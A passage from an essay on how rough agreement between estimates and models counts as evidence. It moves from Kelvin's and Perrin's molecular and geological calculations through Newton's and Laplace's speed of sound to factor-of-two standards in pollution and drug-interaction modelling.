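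One of the methods used surface tension. Stretching a film of water takes about 0.073 joules for each square metre of new surface, and a film has two sides. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules. Stretching a film until it was 0.06 nanometres thick would therefore take as much energy as evaporating it, so water must stop behaving like a continuous liquid at roughly that thickness. The actual distance between molecules in water is about 0.3 nanometres, five times that estimate.

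Kelvin applied similar reasoning to the electrical attraction between thin sheets of zinc and copper. He also argued that glass could not bend different colours by different amounts if its structure were far too fine to affect light waves. The theory of gases gave an estimate of molecular size because larger molecules collide more often, which changes how easily a gas flows and spreads.

Merz (1906) reports an 1883 lecture in which Kelvin combined the results of four methods and put the diameter of molecules between 0.1 and 1 nanometre. That range is right for small molecules such as water. But in 1870 he had used the same methods to put the distance between neighbouring molecules in liquids and solids between 0.005 and 0.1 nanometres, which is too low for water by at least a factor of three. The agreement indicated the scale well but was a poor guide to how narrow the limits should be. Agreement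 was also easier to reach because some of the methods gave only a limit rather than an estimate.

### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The French physicist Jean Perrin had much closer agreement to work with. In 1908 he measured Avogadro's number, N, from Brownian motion, the ceaseless jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. N is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen.

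Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin assumed that grains in water behave like very heavy molecules and thin out in the same way. If their number halves over a height h, then:

N = RT × 0.693 / (mgh)

R is the gas constant, T the temperature, g the acceleration due to gravity, and m the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces. In one preparation, the number of gum grains 0.42 micrometres across halved about every 30 micrometres of height. If the gum is 1.2 times as dense as water, N, Avogadro's number, is about 7 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

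Radioactivity gives N in an entirely different way. Radium shoots out alpha particles, which become helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found that a gram of radium by itself emits 34 billion of them a second, and other measurements showed that it produces 0.039 cubic centimetres of helium a year. A standard amount of helium fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so:

N = 34,000,000,000 × 31,536,000 seconds × 22,400 / 0.039 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³

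In 1913 Perrin published a table of 13 values, some from his own experiments and some from other people's.

| Source of the estimate | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian motion (height, displacement, rotation, diffusion) | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 |
| Scattered light (cloudy fluids, the blue of the sky) | 75, 60 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
| Charged particles suspended in a gas | 68 |
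| Radioactivity (charge, helium, radium lost, energy) | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 |

The largest value is only 1.25 times the smallest. Thirteen independent methods would almost never agree that closely by luck, but these were not all independent. For instance, all the Brownian values depend on the sizes of the grains. If each row counts as one method, and earlier work had already narrowed N to a hundredfold range, the chance of such close agreement by luck is still only about two in a million.

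The errors do seem to have had something in common. Eleven of the 13 values are above the modern one, and the average of all 13 is 66, almost 10% too high. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the average should have been off by only about 1.2, judging by the spread of the values, but it was off by 5.8. This hardly matters for the claim that N is about 6 × 10²³ rather than 10²² or 10²⁵, but the close agreement would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of accuracy.

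Albert Einstein's estimate from sugar solutions shows how disagreement can expose a mistake. In 1905 he calculated N from their viscosity as 2.1 × 10²³, and better data later raised this to about 4 × 10²³. Jacques Bancelin, who worked in Perrin's laboratory, then found that the viscosity of emulsions did not follow Einstein's formula. Einstein asked a colleague, Ludwig Hopf, to check the derivation. Hopf found an error, and correcting it gave 6.56 × 10²³. The correction was sound, but scientists who look for errors only in results that disagree will end up with more agreement than the accuracy of their methods justifies.

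### The ages of the Earth and the Sun

Kelvin also used agreement between methods to defend an age for the Earth, and this time he was badly wrong. He assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot ball and had been cooling from the surface ever since. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness measured in mines and wells gives the age:

age = (starting temperature / gradient)² / (π × thermal diffusivity)

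Kelvin used a value of about 37 square metres a year for thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. According to American Scientist (2007), he took a starting temperature of 3,900°C and a rise of 36°C per kilometre. Dividing the temperature by the rate of rise gives 108 kilometres, and the formula then gives about 100 million years. To allow for uncertainty in his inputs, Kelvin gave a range of 20 million to 400 million years. Scientific American's *Note on Sir William Thomson's Arguments for the Age of the Earth* criticised this range as too wide to settle the age.

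Kelvin assumed that the Sun's heat came from gravity, released as matter fell together to form it. Dividing the Sun's gravitational energy by the rate at which it radiates energy gives roughly 30 million years. The answer is higher if the Sun's matter is concentrated at its centre, and Kelvin concluded that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years.

According to American Scientist, the agreement undoubtedly strengthened Kelvin's confidence. The geologist Archibald Geikie (1902) lists a third argument, from the way tides slow the Earth's rotation, but Kelvin's main case rested on the two heat calculations. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin reported that by 1899 Kelvin had narrowed his estimate of the Earth's age to between 20 million and 40 million years, probably much nearer 20.

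The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's estimate of 100 million years was 45 times too low, a log error of −1.65. As he became more certain, he lowered his estimate to 20 million years, which was 225 times too low.

Even if Kelvin's two methods had been completely independent, their agreement would not have been strong evidence. Two worthless methods whose answers could fall anywhere across ten orders of magnitude would agree to within a factor of ten 19% of the time. Kelvin's results agreed less closely than that, since his range for the Earth's age spanned a factor of 20 and his figure for the Sun's age was only an upper limit.

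### Perry's objection

The engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the mistake in 1894. After failing to convince Kelvin privately, he published his argument in *Nature* the following year. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as it does through solid rock. On that assumption, only about the outermost 100 kilometres would lose much heat in 100 million years. Perry proposed that heat moves more easily deeper down, for example because the interior slowly churns like a thick fluid. The interior would then keep supplying heat to the base of a thin solid outer layer, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface would last much longer. With an outer layer 50 kilometres thick, Perry's model fits the measured gradients at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

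Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because studies of the tides showed that the Earth was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid for hours and still flow over millions of years. He had also considered whether hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that there was no ground for assuming it does, and that Perry's case chiefly depended on that assumption. His reply did not address the argument about a churning interior.

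Many people, including many geologists, believe Kelvin went wrong because he did not know about radioactivity. Rutherford helped spread this story. In a 1904 lecture, with Kelvin in the audience, he said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and that radium was such a source.

Kelvin's mistake in calculating the Earth's age was his assumption about how heat moves inside it. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter show in American Scientist that adding radioactive heat to his calculation barely changes the answer. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but it is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's model, only the heat from the top 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle's volume, could reach the surface in time. Better values for his inputs give an age of 24 million to 96 million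 years, which is still far too low.

Kelvin's estimate for the Sun was wrong for a different reason. The Sun's energy comes from nuclear fusion, and Kelvin had assumed that no unknown source of energy existed. He made the same assumption for the Earth, but it had little effect on that calculation. The two ages therefore agreed because of two separate mistakes. The agreement was less of a coincidence than it sounds, because each mistake left out something that keeps a body hot for longer and so made the age too low.

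### Why one agreement held up

Physicists could test parts of Perrin's case separately. When critics questioned the formula he used to calculate the sizes of his grains, he checked it on the grains themselves. Rutherford and Geiger counted alpha particles electrically, and their count matched the number of flashes the particles made on a screen. An error about gum grains in water would not have affected either count.

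Kelvin had no planet of known age on which to test his cooling formula. Geologists have since been able to test it on the ocean floor, whose age is known and which forms at volcanic ridges and cools as it moves away. The formula describes most of the ocean floor well. It fails near the ridges, where seawater carries heat away, and for floor older than 80 million or 90 million years, where movement in the mantle below matters. With a test like that, Kelvin would have had reason not to apply the formula to the whole history of the Earth.

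Kelvin also gave little weight to contrary evidence. In 1867 he asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history could have lasted a billion years, or even ten billion, and Ramsay said yes to both. Ramsay had no calculation to support this, and American Scientist notes that contemporary geologists' own estimates were often even less accurate than Kelvin's. Still, the disagreement was a reason to examine the assumptions more closely.

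Perrin's table was selective too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, describes a long-standing failure of the theory behind it. If gas molecules are smooth, hard spheres, the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure should be 1.67 times the heat needed at constant volume. Experiments gave 1.4. A test that allowed a factor of two would have missed the problem, but in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell thought the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". He was right that the picture of molecules was flawed, but physicists eventually explained the discrepancy with quantum mechanics, without giving up the idea that gases are made of molecules.

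### Did Perrin prove that molecules exist?

Wesley Salmon argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984) that if matter were not made of molecules, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for very different experiments to give the same number. Molecules explain the agreement because they are a common cause of the effects those experiments measure.

Nancy Cartwright used Perrin's argument to defend a more limited realism in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). A quirk of the apparatus might have produced the number in any one of the experiments, but 13 different quirks would be very unlikely to produce the same number. On her view, this agreement is a good reason to believe in molecules as causes, but we don't have to believe that the laws physicists use to describe them are true.

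Van Fraassen thinks that both arguments misread what Perrin did. Nobody can get N from a column of grains without using equations that already treat matter as made of molecules, just as physicists who measure a mass with weights on a pulley rely on Newton's laws to interpret the result. A good scientific theory has to provide ways to measure its important quantities, and different ways must give the same value. For most of the nineteenth century, the atomic theory could not meet this requirement, since chemists could compare the masses of molecules but could not say what any of them weighed. Perrin's experiments met it, and because they could have disagreed, this was a real success. In van Fraassen's view, though, it showed that the theory worked as an empirical theory, not that it was true. He adds that Perrin's models treated molecules as hard elastic spheres, which nobody now thinks they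 are.

Perrin noted that N can be removed from the results. If a formula for radium and a formula for Brownian motion both give N, setting them equal leaves a relation between things people can observe. Somebody could accept all these relations and stay neutral about molecules. A rival theory on which "everything happens as if there were molecules" makes the same predictions as molecular theory, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. Salmon's side can reply that the rival deserves a low prior probability because all its predictions come from the theory its supporters refuse to believe. The 13 values cannot settle that argument, but they are very strong evidence against a more ordinary rival, in which the experiments measure unrelated things.

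Even so, the agreement on N does not by itself show that matter comes in separate pieces. N could be a constant that links several phenomena, as the speed of light links electricity and magnetism. The evidence for separate pieces comes from the details of the experiments. Rutherford and Geiger could count alpha particles because their needle jerked as each one arrived.

In a 2020 book, Smith and Seth defend Perrin's experiments as exemplary measurements of something nobody could observe directly, despite doubts raised since Perrin's time about whether he measured any property of molecules at all. The doubts arise because Perrin observed grains far larger than molecules and had to assume that a grain has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule in the surrounding liquid. The book's chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* considers what his findings show without that assumption.

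The radium experiments offer some support for the assumption, because counting helium atoms does not depend on it. If the grains had moved with twice the energy of molecules, Perrin's value of N from their heights would have been half the value from helium. The two values in his table, 68.3 and 64, differ by only 7%.

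## Which further tests can turn a rough match into strong evidence?

If a model's prediction is 14% too low, or three times too high, the error may come from its simplifications or from the theory behind it. One way to find out which is to recalculate with more realistic assumptions. If the simplifications caused the error, the prediction should move towards the measurement.

### The improvement test

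In *Idealization, Explanation, and Confirmation* (1980), the philosopher Ronald Laymon pointed out that physicists often accept explanations whose predictions are too far from the measurements to be useful. He proposed that a theory gains support if more realistic assumptions would give better predictions, and loses support if they would not.

Suppose the measured value is 10 and a modeller makes three predictions from each of two models, using fewer simplifications each time. The first model gives 30, 14 and 11, which passes the improvement test because the error shrinks at each step. The second gives 8, 12 and 25, which fails, although anyone who compared only the simplest versions would have preferred it.

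If realism had nothing to do with accuracy, the three errors would be equally likely to fall in any of the six possible orders, so they would shrink steadily as realism increased one time in six. If a true theory would pass this test 80% of the time, passing has a Bayes factor of 4.8. This is nearly as strong as the evidence from a factor-of-ten match when the prior range is 12 decades, and the calculation doesn't need a prior range. With four predictions there are 24 possible orders, and the Bayes factor rises to 19 if the pass rate for a true theory is still 80%.

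Liu, in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*, thinks it is too strict to demand an improvement at every step. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, and it predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of carbon dioxide in a litre at 300 kelvin. The real pressure is about 22.0 bar. The physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected both simplifications. Giving the molecules a size leaves them less room and raises the predicted pressure, so this correction alone makes the prediction worse. Letting them attract one another lowers the pressure.

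| Assumptions about the molecules | Predicted pressure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No size, no attraction | 24.9 bar | 13% too high |
| Size only | 26.1 bar | 18% too high |
| Attraction only | 21.3 bar | 3% too low |
| Size and attraction | 22.4 bar | 2% too high |

A modeller who adds size before attraction fails the strict test, because the prediction gets worse before it gets better. Adding attraction first would pass the test, even though the theory and the final answer are the same.

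Liu considers two looser versions. The first requires only that some refinement improve the prediction, which is too easy. Even the series 8, 12, 25 would pass on a logarithmic scale, because 12 is off from the measurement by a factor of 1.2 and 8 by a factor of 1.25. The second requires that the predictions eventually get arbitrarily close to the measurement, even if some refinements make them worse. That is a better standard, but a modeller with only three or four refinements can't show that a model meets it.

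### Why improvement does not prove a theory true

Laymon (1987), in *Using Scott domains to explicate the notions of approximate and idealized data*, showed that a false theory can improve steadily and a true one can fail to.

Newton's theory of gravity is false, but its prediction for Mercury's orbit improves with every planet added. The pull of Venus moves Mercury's perihelion forward by 278 arcseconds a century. Adding Jupiter raises the total to 431, the Earth to 521, and the remaining planets to 532. Each step brings the prediction closer to the observed 575, but the final total is still 43 short. The theory would therefore pass the strict test but fail the version that requires the predictions to reach the measurement.

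When errors cancel, correcting one of them can make an estimate worse, so a sound refinement can look like a mistake. Mahajan's gasoline estimate, for example, became less accurate with the correct barrel size. If assumptions were judged by whether they improved the match, the wrong size would have seemed better.

Laymon also used the test to argue for scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe things that really exist. He argued that if a theory did not describe something real, its predictions could keep improving only by a miraculous coincidence. He raised the objection that chemists might have produced more and more realistic theories of phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, and that their predictions might have improved too. He replied that the test compares versions of a theory within one framework, and that a new framework can explain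 why the one it replaces worked as well as it did. Liu finds this reply quite effective but doubts that a later theory can always explain an earlier one's success.

Liu's main criticism is that the test treats two kinds of simplification alike. A block could exist without friction, so physicists can test the law of inertia by polishing the surfaces and checking that the block slides further each time. Success suggests that the law is true of frictionless blocks. Molecules could not exist without any size, so no experiment can approach that assumption, and physicists have to change the theory rather than the experiment. Success there does not suggest that sizeless molecules exist.

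It is often unclear what to change with electrons. Physicists treat all electrons as identical, and Liu asks whether that is a simplification or a fact. A better match also cannot single out one law, because a rival law of inertia, on which an undisturbed object slows down too slightly to measure, would pass every test with polished blocks.

Wheeler goes further in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*, arguing that the whole approach is deeply flawed and that simplified theories therefore remain a problem for anyone who infers truth from success. A more modest claim survives these objections. If correcting a particular simplification removes much of the error, that is evidence that the simplification caused that part, provided the modeller did not choose the correction for its effect on the answer.

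### Newton's speed of sound

In *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton showed that the speed of sound in air depends on the square root of the air's pressure divided by its density. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) reports that he calculated 968 feet per second in the first edition of 1687. His own measurements placed the speed between 920 and 1,085, which was consistent with the prediction. By the second edition, better values for the density of air had raised the prediction to 979, but other English observers had measured 1,142, so it was now 14% too low.

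Newton first supposed that the particles of air fill a tenth of the distance sound travels, and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised his calculated speed to 979/0.9, or 1,088. He then supposed that water vapour in the air does not take part in the vibrations. With one part vapour to ten parts air, this added another 5% and brought the speed to 1,142.

The predictions of 979, 1,088 and 1,142 pass the improvement test perfectly. Newton had an argument for the size of the particles. Water is about 870 times as dense as air, and the cube root of 870 is about 9.5, so if the particles are as dense as water, they should be roughly a tenth as wide as the distance between their centres. But he had no evidence that sound crosses the particles instantly or that an eleventh of the air is vapour, and he knew what answer he needed. The historian Richard Westfall called the adjustment for particle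 size "nothing short of deliberate fraud" (quoted in Acoustics Today, 2009).

Physicists of the next century rejected Newton's explanation but could not find a better one. In 1759 Leonhard Euler's best calculation gave 894 feet per second, and he admitted that nobody knew why sound travelled faster than that.

By 1802 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the cause. Squeezing air warms it, and a sound wave squeezes air too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. Newton had assumed that the temperature stays the same. The corrected formula is:

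speed = √(γ × pressure / density)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume.

At first nobody could test this explanation. Laplace's colleague Jean-Baptiste Biot calculated how much the air would have to warm to account for the measured speed of sound, but no one had measured the warming. He could have calculated a suitable amount even if heat had no effect on the speed.

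In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), Laplace thought he had the missing evidence. Two chemists had reported that a volume of air at 1.36 times atmospheric pressure gave off 1.24 times as much heat on cooling as the same volume at atmospheric pressure. From this he reasoned that γ was 0.36/0.24, or 1.5, which gave a speed of about 345 metres per second, 2% above the measured 337. However, Finn explains that both the data and the reasoning were faulty. The chemists should have found 1.36 instead of 1.24. With the correct figure, Laplace's method gives a γ of 1, and his correction disappears.

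Joseph Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter provided good evidence in 1822 by measuring γ without using sound, apparently following an earlier method. The experimenter pumps a little air out of a glass vessel, opens a valve just long enough for the pressure to equalise with the air outside, and closes it. The air that rushes in compresses and warms the air already there, and the pressure drops again as the vessel cools. If the pressure is below atmospheric by a at the start and by b after cooling, γ is about a/(a − b). For example, 10 millimetres of mercury at the start and 2.7 after cooling would give 1.37.

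Gay-Lussac and Welter found a γ of 1.3748. This made Laplace's prediction 337.7 metres per second, 1% below a new measurement of 340.9. An exact match would require a γ of about 1.40. If γ were unrelated to the speed of sound and equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the experiment would have come within 0.05 of that value only 10% of the time, so the agreement has a Bayes factor of up to 10 in favour of Laplace's explanation. Newton's adjustments provide almost no such evidence, because he was free to choose them. Laplace's final figure also included an allowance for water vapour, which raised the speed by 0.17%, about a thirtieth of the increase Newton had needed from water vapour.

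Judging by closeness alone would have meant preferring a worse explanation than Laplace's. In 1830 the English physicist John Herapath used a factor of √2, or 1.414, in place of γ. His calculated speed was closer to the measurement than Laplace's, but no measurement outside the study of sound supported his derivation.

### Tracing what is left over

In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher George Smith argues that astronomers tested Newton's theory of gravity by looking for the causes of its errors. In nearly every decade after Newton, some calculated orbit disagreed with observation, but astronomers generally did not treat this as evidence against the theory. A calculated orbit describes where a planet would be if only the forces in the calculation acted on it, so if the theory is right, a persistent discrepancy means the calculation has left something out.

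Smith's test is whether astronomers can find the missing cause of a discrepancy. The cause has to be robust, meaning that it has other effects they can check. They then add it to the calculation and look for the next discrepancy, which is usually smaller.

For example, in 1919 the mathematician Ernest Brown published tables of the Moon's motion based on more than 1,400 gravitational terms, but he needed one extra term, with no known cause, to match the observations. Without it, the Moon strayed from its calculated position by up to 15 arcseconds, less than a hundredth of its own width, in a cycle lasting about 225 years. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the Earth was turning unevenly and throwing off the astronomers, who used its rotation as their clock.

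An unreliable clock would make every moving body appear out of place, with larger errors for faster bodies. The Moon moves about half an arcsecond every second, so an error of 15 arcseconds means the clock is wrong by about 27 seconds. Mercury moves through about a third of the Moon's orbital angle in the same time, so it should show the same wave with a height of about 5 arcseconds. An extra force on the Moon would not produce that pattern in Mercury.

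In 1939 the astronomer Harold Spencer Jones found the wave in the records of Mercury, and smaller versions of it in those of Venus and the Sun. Atomic clocks later confirmed that the Earth's rotation is uneven.

Smith thinks this was stronger evidence for the theory than if Brown's calculation had matched the Moon from the start. Astronomers fit many of the numbers in such a calculation to observations, so a match may partly reflect the fitting. But leaving out any one of a large share of the other terms would have hidden a wave of 15 arcseconds.

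Newton's theory passed tests like this for two centuries, although it was not exactly true. The tests still supported it as a very close approximation, and they supported the causes it had revealed. Astronomers never found a robust Newtonian cause for Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds, but Smith argues that the causes they had found survived the change of theory. Neptune still disturbs Uranus, and the other planets still account for 532 arcseconds of the movement of Mercury's perihelion.

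Failure can also take a long time to recognise. Astronomers knew about Mercury's discrepancy for 56 years before Einstein explained it, and for most of that time it looked no more serious than several others that had ordinary explanations. Some discrepancies were not real. In 1895 the astronomer Simon Newcomb reported one in the orbit of Venus that was three times its probable error, and it vanished when somebody repeated the work in the 1950s.

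*Closing the Loop* describes errors small enough to have a recognisable pattern. But when a model is off by a factor of three, many omissions could explain the gap, and several may be acting at once. *Idealizations, Approximations and Confirmation in Science* (1994) suggests that Bayesian theory can use such a gap by treating it as the evidence. If a model's known simplifications should make its prediction about three times too high, a prediction that is three times too high supports the model better than an exact match would.

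### Four practical tests

Modellers can check a rough match in several ways, and each catches a different kind of failure.

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try the method on a case with a known answer | A method that gives wrong answers | A method that works there but not in the case of interest |
| Measure intermediate quantities | Errors that cancel in the final number | Errors in steps that nobody can measure |
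| Vary one approximation at a time | A result that depends on a doubtful choice | An error shared by every version |
| Predict how the answer changes across conditions | A number adjusted to fit one case | A wrong mechanism that varies in the same way |

White and colleagues ran simulated experiments with a known answer, and their model of growth factors failed to match it. Passing such a test is less informative if the known case is too easy. For instance, someone who had tried Kelvin's cooling formula only on young ocean floor would have trusted it too much.

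Measuring intermediate quantities is the best defence against cancelling errors, as the heat capacity of Drude's electrons showed. It can also resolve an apparent discrepancy. For decades, astronomers searched for another planet to explain small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. In 1993 Myles Standish recalculated the orbit using a more accurate mass for Neptune, measured during a spacecraft's visit, and the irregularities disappeared.

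Varying one approximation at a time can identify the cause of an error or rule out a possible cause. Newton's calculation of how fast the Moon's orbit turns gave only half the observed rate. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut at first proposed changing the law of gravity. He then kept the law and included smaller terms he had left out, and the calculation gave the full rate. By contrast, when Joseph-Louis Lagrange dropped Newton's assumption that air particles swing like pendulums, the calculated speed of sound did not change, so the assumption had not caused the error. Both calculations gave too low a speed because they left out the heat produced when sound compresses air.

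Changing one thing at a time can mislead when two approximations interact. In the carbon dioxide example, giving the molecules a size makes the prediction worse if the model leaves out the attraction between them, but better if the model includes it. When practical, modellers should therefore also try the changes together.

Testing predictions under different conditions would have shown that Newton's adjustment for particle size was wrong. At eight times the density, air particles are half as far apart, so they would fill a fifth of the distance between their centers instead of a tenth. Under Newton's adjustment, sound would travel 12.5% faster at the same temperature. Its speed actually hardly changes, as Laplace's formula predicts, because pressure and density rise together.

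Newcomb's treatment of Mercury failed in the same way. He needed accurate tables, so he allowed for the missing 43 arcseconds with an adjustment equivalent to changing the exponent in the inverse-square law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. He chose the number to fit Mercury and applied the same rule to the other inner planets. Smith compares the results with later measurements and with general relativity, which has no number to adjust.

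| Planet | Newcomb's adjustment (arcseconds a century) | General relativity | Later measured discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Venus | 17.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Earth | 10.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The adjustment fits Mercury almost perfectly, but it gives about twice the correct value for Venus and the Earth and four times the correct value for Mars. The measurements available to Newcomb were too uncertain to show this clearly. Even with perfect measurements, a tolerance of a factor of ten would have hidden these errors, since all four of his numbers would have fallen within it.

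## Why do some applied fields accept errors of a factor of two?

People who model air pollution or drug interactions often accept predictions that are off by a factor of two, and both fields have standards that allow this. Physicists usually want to know why a prediction is off by that much, but these modelers need numbers for practical decisions, and the quantities they predict can vary so much that even a perfect model would often be wrong.

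### Scoring an air-pollution model

A dispersion model predicts how the concentration of gas or smoke changes as the wind carries it away from its source. To test a model, researchers release a harmless tracer gas and measure it with samplers downwind. They can then score the model by FAC2, the share of predictions that fall between half and twice the measured value. If a sampler measures 90 units, any prediction from 45 to 180 counts as a success.

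*Air quality model performance evaluation* (Chang and Hanna, 2004) suggested that a good model should have a relative mean bias below about 30% and a relative scatter below about a factor of two. The usual threshold for FAC2, the fraction of predictions within a factor of two of the observations, is 0.5, so a model can pass even if nearly half of its predictions miss by more than that factor. The paper recommended using several measures together because no single one is best.

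In 2012 they proposed looser limits for cities. The average prediction can be off by up to a factor of two, the random scatter can reach about 2.4 times the average concentration, and FAC2 has to exceed only 0.3. These limits apply to the highest reading at each distance from the release, so a model that sends the gas down the wrong street could still meet them. Such a model would do badly on a separate limit, which covers the differences between predictions and readings at the same places. A model has to meet the whole set of limits in at least half of the field experiments.

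Turbulence is the main justification for such loose limits. A dispersion model typically predicts the average of many releases in the same weather, but an experiment measures only one of them. Suppose a model predicts the median concentration exactly, and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of a factor of three. Only 47% of them will be within a factor of two of the prediction, so even a model with no errors would narrowly fail the 0.5 threshold. If the standard deviation were a factor of six, the share would fall to 30%.

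Modellers can also base a threshold on what existing models achieve. One proposal for fine-particle pollution in China has two levels, one based on the best performance currently expected and the other on what most studies can meet. Such thresholds show how a model compares with others, but even the best available model may be too inaccurate for a particular decision.

### Many cases, and two kinds of error

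A single success is weak evidence for a model. If a concentration could be anywhere in a range of four orders of magnitude, a worthless model has a 15% chance of coming within a factor of two. But its chance of doing so in at least 10 of 20 unrelated cases is only about 1 in 4,000. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has an 87% chance of reaching 10, so passing this test favours it over the worthless model by a Bayes factor of about 3,500.

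Twenty samplers in one experiment all depend on the same wind, so they are not independent tests of a model. If the model has the wind direction wrong, many of its predictions will fail together. This is a good reason to require success in several experiments. Users also need many scored cases, not one good match, to learn how often to expect a large error.

FAC2 does not distinguish consistent bias from random scatter. If log errors are normally distributed, a model with wide scatter but no overall tendency to predict too high or too low can have a FAC2 of 50%, and so can a model that consistently predicts about twice the observed value.

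| Typical bias | Scatter | FAC2 | FAC2 after halving every prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Factor of 2.8 | 50% | 41% |
| Twice too high | Factor of 1.2 | 50% | Over 99% |

Dividing its predictions by two almost completely corrects the consistently high model, provided its bias stays the same in new cases, but no such simple correction works for the model with the wide scatter. Reporting only the average bias would also be misleading, because a model that predicts 10 where the reading is 100, and 100 where it is 10, has an average bias of zero even though both predictions are wrong by a factor of ten.

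### The two-fold rule for drug interactions

Some drugs block the enzymes that break down other drugs. To measure the effect, researchers plot the affected drug's concentration in the blood over time and calculate the area under the curve, which represents the body's total exposure to that drug. The interaction ratio is the exposure with the blocking drug divided by the exposure without it, so a ratio of 1 means no interaction.

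Under the two-fold rule, a predicted ratio is a success if it is between half and twice the observed one. Guest and colleagues (2011), in *Critique of the Two-fold Measure of Prediction Success for Ratios*, pointed out that this makes success too easy when the interaction is weak. For example, if a second drug raises exposure to the first by 80%, the observed ratio is 1.8. A model that predicts no interaction gives a ratio of 1, which passes because it is 0.56 times the observed value.

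A model that predicts no interaction for every pair of drugs is correct to within a factor of two whenever the observed ratio is between 0.5 and 2. If 60 of the 100 pairs in a database are in that range, the model scores 60% without containing any pharmacology. A factor of two is a wide tolerance here because the ratio for a weak interaction was already expected to fall in a narrow range.

The proposed remedy is a tolerance that shrinks as the observed ratio, R, approaches 1:

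tolerance = (1 + 2(R − 1)) / R

The highest acceptable prediction is then 2R − 1, so the predicted increase in exposure can be at most twice the observed increase. The lowest is R divided by the tolerance. When R is exactly 1, only a perfect prediction would pass, so a second version of the formula allows for variability in the observed ratio. It replaces the first 1 with 1.25, which gives the limits in the last column.

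| Observed ratio | Two-fold rule | Narrower limits | With allowance for variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 to 2.0 | 1.0 only | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 to 3.6 | 1.25 to 2.6 | 1.14 to 2.85 |
| 5.0 | 2.5 to 10 | 2.8 to 9.0 | 2.7 to 9.25 |

The prediction of no interaction now fails when the observed ratio is 1.8. For strong interactions, the limits are close to the old ones.

Guest and colleagues compared the two methods on interactions involving midazolam, a sedative. Measured accuracy fell by 21% under the narrower limits, and fell most where the interaction was weak or absent. Allowing for variability doubled the success rate for those cases. Earlier studies had reported that predictions were less accurate for stronger interactions, but this trend disappeared under the narrower limits. It seems to have arisen at least partly because predictions of weak interactions passed too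 easily under the wider limits.

Even the narrower limits don't account for how dangerous an error would be. Doubling a patient's exposure may be harmless with one drug and cause serious bleeding with another, so no single tolerance can be right for every drug.

### Can anyone verify these models?

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. They worried about models that governments used to justify decisions such as where to store nuclear waste.

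They argue that natural systems are open. A mathematical proof is closed because it contains everything that matters to its conclusion. A groundwater model also needs facts about the rock, which scientists know only from scattered measurements. These measurements are often made at a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, which may be metres or kilometres across. Modellers have to fill the gaps with assumptions. If a prediction fails, they may not know which assumption is wrong. If it succeeds, a different model might have given the same answer, or two errors might have cancelled out.

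Oreskes and colleagues use an example to show why a match does not prove a model true. Somebody says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." The next day you find them at home revising it and conclude that it is raining. But the weather might be lovely, and they may have decided that the paper was important.

They also distrust a common way of testing models. A modeller fits the model to half of the data, then "verifies" it on the other half. The second comparison usually goes badly, and the modeller adjusts the model again. The second half of the data has then become part of the fitting, so the model has not passed an independent test.

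Much of this applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, because no number of successful predictions can prove a theory. They also allow that matches with observations can confirm a model to some degree, especially many matches in varied conditions. Their argument is therefore a good reason to stop calling models "verified", but it does not help a city planner decide whether to use one. Rykiel (1996) found a similar confusion in ecology, where some researchers called validation essential and others called it impossible.

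### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of trying to confirm it. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is no point in testing whether the whole model is true. On her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a specified way and in specified circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose.

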